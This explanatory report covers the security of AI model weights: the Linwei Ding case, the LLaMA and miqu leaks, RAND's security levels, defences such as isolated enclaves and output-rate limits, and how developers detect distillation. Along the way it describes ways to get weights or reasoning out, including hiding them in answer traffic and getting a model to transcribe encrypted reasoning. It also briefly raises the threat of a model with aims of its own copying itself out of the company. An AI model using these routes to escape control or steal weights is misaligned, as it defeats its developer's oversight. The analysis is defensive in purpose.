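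The uploads began the same month Ding spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a small Beijing technology company. Rongshu soon offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. That August the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. According to The Wire China, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job.

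In 2023 Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He planned to sell software for connecting large numbers of AI chips. In November he presented the plan in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. On one slide he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While he was away, an intern swiped Ding's badge at Google's office in California so that he seemed to be there.

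Google took about nineteen months to discover the uploads. Its software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, and Ding's copying had removed the author names and folder details that would have helped it recognise confidential documents. In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 files he had uploaded, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job. He signed a statement saying he had deleted Google's confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

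At the end of December, somebody outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google cut off his access within about an hour, checked his laptop's records and found the earlier uploads. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home the next day, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing. Ding might well have escaped if he had not advertised his plans, which a spy quietly giving the documents to an intelligence service would have had no reason to do.

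On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required prosecutors to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that they did not have to show that the government sponsored it, according to Courthouse News.

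The evidence fell well short of an FBI official's claim, after the verdict, that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". It showed that by late 2023 he was courting state bodies. He had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. He also told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if MiraclePlus took part. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone.

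The timing also undermined the espionage charge. Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023, but the contacts with state bodies that prosecutors relied on came that autumn. Prosecutors pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December, after those contacts. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets.

On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. The evidence suggested only that in late 2023 Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The Chinese state may have encouraged the theft indirectly by making AI infrastructure profitable,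 but the trial did not show that it ordered the theft or received the documents.

The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also imposed two years of supervised release, restitution of about $189,000 and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

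The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities on 19 October. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake in the company. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus a 7 per cent stake. Both accounts could be true if the parties signed but no money changed hands. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

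The documents probably would not have let Zhisuan build what Ding promised. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could reproduce Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. He had a reason to favour Ding's side, but a Chinese fund had also turned down an earlier version of the project because the technical details were too thin. Ding and his partner at Rongshu had planned to buy a large number of advanced Nvidia chips because their software needed them to run. The documents could still have saved capable engineers many months of trial and error.

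### Known thefts and leaks of weights

No public evidence shows that a foreign state has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and asked how they protected those weights. In the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper notes that few cases of stolen weights are known. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

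Khanna wrote that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click by stealing model weights. That is true of the lead in models at the time of the theft, but it exaggerates the longer-term damage, because the American company would still have its researchers and chips and would probably already be training a better model.

The best-known leaks of weights did not involve a state. In February 2023 Meta offered a family of models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta had given the files to many outsiders, so nobody needed to break into its network to leak them.

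In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral depended on its customer's staff to keep the file secret, just as a developer depends on its cloud host.

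Other thefts may have remained secret. A company that discovers one has reason to hide it, for fear of lawsuits and lost customers, and a government may keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources. The thief gains more by using the model privately than by revealing the theft. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. It does not allege a theft of weights in any of its five main findings, but its report also has a classified annex.

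The victim may not know either, because hackers skilled enough to get past a company's defences may also be skilled enough to leave no trace. In December 2026 the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* reported on security reviews of the two companies. The reviews placed both at level three or below on RAND's five-level scale for how well developers protect weights, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). That may be enough against criminals but not against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against such attackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

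An example with invented figures shows how little the lack of a publicly known theft proves. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has happened, and that a theft would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. If no theft becomes public, the probability that one happened falls only to about 44 per cent. If a theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, it would fall to about 9 per cent. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services has a good estimate of how likely a theft is to become public.

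Weak security does not show that a theft happened, and the behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that they do not have the weights of the leading American models. If Anthropic's accusations are true, those companies paid for tens of millions of Claude's answers and risked exposure. A company with a recent copy of Claude would have had little reason to do so. This is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which could keep a stolen model to themselves.

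### How long a stolen model keeps its value

The value of a stolen model depends on its lead over the best lawful alternative, and that lead shrinks quickly. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A state that stole a closed model on its release day could therefore expect a comparable model to be free to download about four months later.

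Suppose the stolen model is worth $500 million a month more than the best lawful alternative on the day of the theft, and this advantage falls steadily to zero over four months. The average advantage is $250 million a month, so the theft is worth $1 billion in total. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, it misses the most valuable month and gains only about $560 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a delay of a few weeks matters so much.

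LLaMA lost its value at a similar pace. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, the model's successor, which anyone could download and most businesses could use. A company that had built a product on the leaked weights could then switch to a better model without breaking Meta's rules.

The four-month lag is an average and could understate how long the advantage from stolen weights lasts. Open-weight models may match a closed model's general score but take longer to match its best skill. A thief may also take a model months before its release, or one that the developer never intends to sell. And Epoch measured the lag while Chinese laboratories were allegedly distilling American models. If American companies stopped the distillation and the open-weight models fell further behind, stolen weights would keep their value longer.

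Hackers who stay in a developer's network can also take each new model as it appears. Each copy would still lose value, but the hackers would always have a recent one. A developer that discovers a theft therefore needs to know whether the hackers still have access, even though it can do nothing about the copy already taken.

Some benefits of stealing a model also last after the model has lost its lead. Shortly before the Financial Times article appeared, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, US authorities stressed that the danger was neither immediate nor general. But foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages to read later. If one of them stole a tool that could decrypt those messages, it would still have the information it gained after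 everyone else had the same tool.

A model that could automate AI research would be a much bigger exception. An ordinary stolen model loses its value because the thief cannot improve it as fast as other developers improve theirs. This model could supply the know-how the thief lacks. The thief could run many copies at once to work out better training methods, write the code and run the experiments, and each improvement would help to produce the next.

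If a state's laboratories are four months behind a model that the state steals, and the model is an ordinary one, they catch up with it after four months and the theft no longer helps them. But if the model doubles the speed of their research and they can build directly on it, after four months they will be eight months of ordinary progress beyond it. Without the theft, they would only just have reached its level. Even if they then developed an equally good automated researcher, they would remain eight months of ordinary progress behind where the theft would have put them. The advantage from the theft has grown from four months to eight, and it lasts after the stolen model becomes obsolete.

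A smaller effect on research would make the theft much less valuable. If the stolen model sped up the laboratories' work by only a tenth and could not help them build on its capabilities, four months of use would give them less than half a month of extra progress. A state might also be able to get much of that help by renting access to a model. Anthropic's allegations that Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude in their AI research suggest that companies already do this. Stealing the weights would be far more valuable if the developer did not sell access to its best research model.

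The thief would also need chips to run the automated researchers and to train the models they designed. A state with few chips could not double its research speed just by making more copies of the stolen weights. The developer would still have the same model and, if it had more chips, could keep increasing its lead after the theft.

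## Protecting model weights

If a rival state won't respect a developer's ownership of its model, protection seems to depend mostly on preventing theft, because good security works whether or not the thief believes in intellectual property.

Protecting model weights only requires making theft too unlikely to succeed or too expensive to be worth trying. This is much harder to do against a state than against a gang, so a developer has to choose which attackers it intends to stop.

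### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of this choice use terms from the 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. RAND sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest category a system could probably defeat. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives the number of people and amount of money involved in the larger operations.

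| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Very small |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Small, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorists and disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced people, or one insider |
| SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | About 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
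| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. An attacker can exploit a flaw in software, steal a password or find an old copy on a poorly guarded server. A spy can bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before the developer receives it, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some require only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for state-level attackers.

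Strong security in one place does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. RAND therefore recommends independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the next. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Even a developer at the right security level can have its weights stolen, because RAND defines the levels as stopping most attacks, not all. If each state operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40 per cent.

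In 2024 RAND thought developers could take most of the urgent steps, such as centralising the weights and giving fewer people access, within about a year. It thought the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take about five years. It wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", meaning that nobody could then protect a model connected to the internet from a top-priority state operation.

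These judgements are more reliable for the lower security levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. There is little public evidence for either view, because the best state hackers rarely get caught and governments rarely publish what they find.

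### Designs for the highest level

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) says the study set a standard that many frontier laboratories now use. Although this is RAND's assessment of its own work, later researchers have built on it. The most detailed effort to do so comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026.

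The draft focuses on things that a developer cannot arrange quickly, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and a system for vetting staff. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This roughly matches RAND's earlier estimate of five years.

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Such a laboratory would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep the model off the internet without giving up the model's main benefit, unlike a company that depends on serving millions of customers.

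RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes SL5 data centres that developers could build today from proven technologies. The centres would run finished models but not train new ones. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, would control what enters and leaves. The software would be fixed and few people could go inside. RAND recommends such centres for national security work, emergency response and trials, but acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

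This doesn't contradict the earlier view that SL5 was out of reach, because securely running one finished model for a few users is much easier than protecting a whole research laboratory. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that combining proven components will produce a secure system is still untested.

The US government has also begun to work on standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analyses the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their defences. NIST's agenda for a workshop on the subject (2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's SL5 draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), ordinary data-centre standards neglect several problems, such as securing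 the copies of a model that a developer saves during training and monitoring networks that carry so much data.

These measures protect know-how much less well than they protect weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, points out that weights are easier to defend partly because nobody can memorise a terabyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate set of five security levels for know-how, with 44 attack routes.

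### How the main measures work and fail

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. A security team can watch twenty machines much more closely than two thousand. Most employees only need to use the model, so the developer can give them a narrow software interface that returns the model's answers but never the weights themselves.

Protecting weights becomes harder once a model has many customers, because the developer needs copies on thousands of chips, often in other companies' buildings. The interface may also have a flaw that lets a hacker reach the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

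Two-person approval means that no employee can copy or move the weights alone. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, the chance that two chosen at random would both do so is one in ten thousand. But a thief may choose a friend as the second person, and the second person may also approve requests out of habit or politeness. The intern at Google who scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him did the kind of favour that would defeat this rule. A hacker who controls both employees' computers may not need either of them to agree.

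Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this can work for a running model. The hardware receives the decryption key only after proving cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the rest of the computer, including its administrator's account, cannot read them.

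The method depends on the chip, and current chips aren't secure enough. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and commercial manufacturers don't claim that their chips resist attackers who can physically open the machine. An attacker can also extract the weights by combining approved operations that are harmless separately. Fixing these weaknesses in hardware takes years, so a laboratory has to persuade its chip supplier to start well before it needs the fix.

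Staff vetting is meant to keep out people likely to steal and to detect changes in employees' circumstances. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of sensitivity. The lowest requires basic checks, while the highest two require verified interviews with employees and their referees, followed by intensive monitoring at work. But an honest person can pass every check and later face a threat against a relative. Private companies also lack a government's power to investigate applicants, and the task force doesn't know whether vetting without state help can ever be good enough for SL5.

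An isolated network has no connection to the internet. In the task force's design, the most sensitive weights stay in an inner zone called the weight enclave, within a larger isolated network. Only tested and signed programs run inside the enclave, while AI agents carry out their experiments outside it. Shielding stops the equipment's electromagnetic signals from leaving the building, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

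Isolation makes theft much harder but cannot prevent it entirely. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the well-protected organisations that attackers have penetrated. New training data and software still have to enter an isolated network, and either could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious training data prepared by a skilled adversary.

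### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights gives the defender another option. A device on the outgoing cable can limit how many bits pass through each second, whatever the software on either side tries to do. If a file contains S bytes and the limit is R bits per second, the transfer takes

t = 8S/R

because a byte has eight bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same file takes about 9.3 days.

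| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | Half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

The limit on outgoing data can be much lower where a data center needs to send out very little. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying out a fairly small model, with 70 billion parameters, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits per second.

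Delay greatly reduces the value of a theft only if it is long compared with the model's lead. In the earlier invented example, stealing a model on its release day was worth $1 billion because the model's advantage lasted four months. A nine-day transfer would still leave the thief about $850 million, while a 93-day transfer would leave less than $60 million. A limit of 10 megabits per second is therefore useful mainly because it gives the developer nine days to notice the theft. If the thief loses the connection halfway, the incomplete file is worth much less than half the value of the full model.

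Compression weakens the limit. Developers often store each parameter in one byte, but a model can usually work with less precise numbers. If the thief stores each parameter in half a byte, a one-terabyte model shrinks to half a terabyte and takes half as long to transfer. The copy may be slightly worse than the original, but a thief may accept that. An intruder who controls some of the developer's chips could also train a much smaller model on the original's answers and steal that instead.

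Ordinary customer traffic is a bigger problem for a limit on outgoing data. Suppose a popular service produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would cut off most customers. If the limit were 32 megabits per second, a thief who could use all of it would extract one terabyte in under three days. The thief would more likely hide the weights in a small part of the normal traffic, perhaps as tiny changes to the answers sent to accounts it controls. At 1 per cent of the traffic, extracting the terabyte would take more than nine months.

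A developer that keeps the same model in several data centres has to limit the total rate at which data can leave all of them. If ten data centres each allow 10 megabits per second, a thief who has broken into all ten can copy a different tenth of a one-terabyte model from each and finish in about 22 hours.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest reducing that output, for instance by deleting the model's chain of thought before an answer crosses the boundary. They also forbid network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

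The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right, but about different systems. A strict limit is ideal for a research model that sends out a few pages of results a day, but not for a chatbot with a hundred million users.

### What developers promise

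The large developers publish policies that require stronger security for more dangerous models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the 2025 versions. Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

| Developer | Document | Attackers or level of security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that specifically target the company |
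| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Security controls that depend on the model's capability, with no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Roughly RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capability |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No attacker named; for the riskiest models, access for a few experts and protection as far as is practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | A "motivated non-state actor" |

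None of the five promised to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. Google DeepMind's policy was the easiest to compare with RAND's levels, which also made it easy to criticise. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, objected that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also criticised OpenAI for not committing to any concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. A vague promise is harder to break, so a developer that names a modest level may deserve more credit than one that names none.

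A policy also describes what a company intends to do, which may differ from what it has done. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, since the companies had published no such assessments. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or below, which suggests that SL5, the highest level, was still far off.

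Outsiders have confirmed very little else. There is no public list of audited security levels, and the reviewers' detailed findings are unpublished. Developers can reasonably withhold the details, because a full report on their defences would help an attacker. But they could let an independent auditor test the system and publish only the level reached. An auditor needs an agreed standard to test against, so the drafts from NIST and the task force matter even before anybody builds an SL5 facility.

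Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to see how a government might enforce such a standard. The strictest of their four options is a law covering every developer of high-risk models, with inspections, government hackers who test the defences, and the power to suspend operations. Making security a condition of selling to the government would cost less, but developers could avoid it by not doing so. Certification by an industry body would give developers weaker incentives, and voluntary cooperation would give them the weakest. Mitch and colleagues think only the law has much chance of enforcing defences against states, and that it would also cost the industry the most.

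### The price of security

Strict security slows research because engineers cannot quickly try many ideas when every program has to be tested and signed. At SL5, RAND would have a developer leave an urgent fault unrepaired rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network. The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity and make collaboration harder.

The delay can still be worth accepting. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a foreign rival and security measures slow its research by a tenth. A rival working at the developer's original pace would need forty months to catch up, whereas a theft could give it the same model within days. But domestic competitors that don't adopt the same measures may overtake the developer much sooner. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security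 team, treats incentives as one of the main reasons the problem is so hard.

Nevo gives a second reason to expect companies to spend too little on security. Much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on other people. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the flaw would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

For many models, though, SL5 would be a waste of money. A developer cannot sensibly spend billions to protect an ordinary chatbot from theft if a comparable open-weight model appears about four months later. The highest security levels make more sense for a model that has an unusual military use or could automate AI research and so give the thief a growing advantage. Because developers may discover such abilities only after training, they need to prepare the secure facility before they know which model will require it.

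*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that attention to the most advanced models may distract governments from basic precautions elsewhere, such as protection against phishing and proper checks on who can log in. Those precautions matter for weights too, because a developer's elaborate security does little good if a supplier with access to the same file uses weak passwords. RAND similarly recommends that developers generally put one security level properly in place before spending heavily on the next.

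### Should the state guard the weights?

A company is at a disadvantage against an intelligence service that can spend $1 billion on one operation. The company may not know that a foreign agency has bought one of its suppliers or threatened one of its engineers, although its own government might. That government can also investigate job applicants more thoroughly than the company can, and supply encryption equipment that private buyers cannot get. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies.

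Nevo proposes that the US government start with small, secure data centres that only run models, then build full-scale SL5 facilities with the industry. The government would own the buildings and operate them with private partners, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Government hackers would test the most important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins that commercial testers cannot imitate. IFP, the Washington think tank that published his essay, has since recommended that federal agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

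Government protection would not guarantee that model weights are secure. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security includes several American intelligence agencies. A building holding every leading company's weights would also be a more tempting target than any one company's data centre, and a single traitor there could do more damage.

A government that controls the facility could also decide who may use the most capable models, and could use them itself for surveillance or against its political opponents. Secrecy would make such abuse harder to discover. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate on their own soil. A state-run facility would let such a service reach the weights without breaking in.

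The state could provide much of the benefit without taking possession of the weights, however. It could share intelligence about planned attacks, vet staff who agree to it and test a company's defences, while the company kept the weights in its own building. Where only a government site would be secure enough, the company could hold one of two keys needed to decrypt the model, and courts or legislators could oversee the model's use. A determined government could still force the company to hand over its key, but the company would know and could object. These arrangements seem better suited to most frontier models than full government control, which is easier to justify for a model that could seriously alter the balance of power.

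### When AI does the hacking

RAND defined its attackers by how many skilled people and how much money an operation had. AI that can find software flaws and write attack programs makes those measures a weaker guide to what an attacker can do. If ten criminals with a capable model can do the work of a hundred specialists, a developer at SL3 could face an attack that used to require a state. The same defences would then stop fewer of the people who want the weights.

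Defenders can also use AI models to find flaws in software. A large technology company may have billions of lines of code, far more than its staff could check, and a model could search them for flaws and rewrite the weakest parts. A developer also has its newest model before anyone outside does, so it can look for its own mistakes first. Nevo nevertheless expects attackers to benefit sooner. An attacker needs only one working method and can use it at once, while a company has to test and approve each repair before installing it on every affected machine.

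AI agents inside the company add another risk. An agent that writes code or runs experiments around the clock may have as much access as a senior engineer, and an outsider might trick it into helping with a theft. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that a model with aims of its own might try to copy itself to computers outside the company, which they treat as a form of insider threat. Many of the defences against spies would help, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat.

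Better hacking weakens some defences more than others. AI will probably make it easier to find a flaw in an interface, imitate a manager's voice or write a message that persuades an employee to reveal a password. But it cannot send a terabyte through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in an afternoon, so it would have to find another way to get the data out that quickly. As AI hackers improve, developers have more reason to rely on physical limits and isolation rather than on software that nobody has broken yet.

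## Detecting and limiting extraction by users

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, a copier could still reproduce much of the model's skill through distillation, because the developer sells the model's answers. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second and a copier wants 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. The service produces that much text in about nine hours. If the copier spreads the collection over three months, its answers make up only about 0.4 per cent of the service's output.

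Individual requests may also look innocent. A laboratory that wants to improve its own model's programming asks Claude to fix a bug, just as honest customers do. The developer therefore has to look for other signs of copying or give everybody less to copy, and both measures place some of the burden on honest customers.

### Identity, location and payment

To copy a model by querying it, a user first needs an account. When Anthropic sees signs that somebody is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This keeps out casual users, but people in the grey market already forge documents and recruit real people to pass such checks.

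The checks still make copying more expensive, especially if the developer finds bad accounts quickly. In an invented example, a copier wants 16 million exchanges and each verified account costs $20. If each account lasts for 2,000 exchanges, the copier needs 8,000 accounts and pays $160,000. If the developer closes each account after 100 exchanges, the copier needs 160,000 accounts and pays $3.2 million.

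Honest customers have to hand over identity documents, and some will refuse. Others will fail the check because they have no document the company accepts, or because they are travelling and seem to be in the wrong country.

Usage and payment patterns can also reveal extraction. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare what a subscription costs with how much its owner uses it, and to look for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. CyberInsider reports that the agencies also list round-the-clock activity and accounts shared across many network addresses as warning signs. Anthropic says the accounts it attributes to Alibaba used throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards.

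All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A small software company may leave a coding agent running all night, and someone who values privacy may use a throwaway address. The signs justify looking more closely at an account, but they are weak grounds for banning it.

### Classifiers

A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, can check incoming requests for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic does this in two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company had already used this design to block dangerous content, as its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains. A classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because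 it doesn't refuse anything itself. If the first stage wrongly flagged 5 per cent of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2 per cent of those, together they would block one legitimate request in a thousand.

Anthropic claims a lower false-positive rate, of less than 0.1 per cent. But extraction attempts may also be rare. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 attempts and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would block 950 attempts and about 1,000 honest requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be honest.

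Some of those people would also have to pay. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests in order to make repeated probing expensive, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Refunding customers who successfully challenge a refusal would make this fairer.

### Linking accounts to one organisation

A copier can spread its requests across so many accounts that none looks unusual. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, an average of at most four each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot AI, but could not tell whether one actor was behind all the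 activity.

Investigators make these links by looking for similar wording, shared payment methods and requests that follow the same timing pattern. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because a copier can easily replace accounts closed one at a time. Even a large ban may not be enough. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

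Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who treats everyone on a proxy network as one organisation will therefore punish some users for what others did.

### Hiding the reasoning

The developer can also limit customers to a summary of the chain of thought. But the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with the next request, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains.

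The model can read the encrypted copy even though the customer cannot. In the July campaign, some operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that they did not break the encryption or get into a database. Independent researchers found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that month. They gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model transcribed it. These attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

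The companies have since restricted where the encrypted reasoning will work. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Anthropic stops its older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of its newer ones. Only the organisation that made the original request can reuse reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model.

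These restrictions affect honest developers too. Their programs may edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers have had to change their software. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. The reasoning is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a summary may leave that sign out.

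Hiding the reasoning may also protect a model less than the companies hope. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what a customer sees, including summaries. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less.

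OpenAI concluded that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The result supports this conclusion for a copier with plenty of computing power. It also suggests that a copier with good training methods of its own can learn a lot from the outputs every customer sees.

### Secretly giving worse answers

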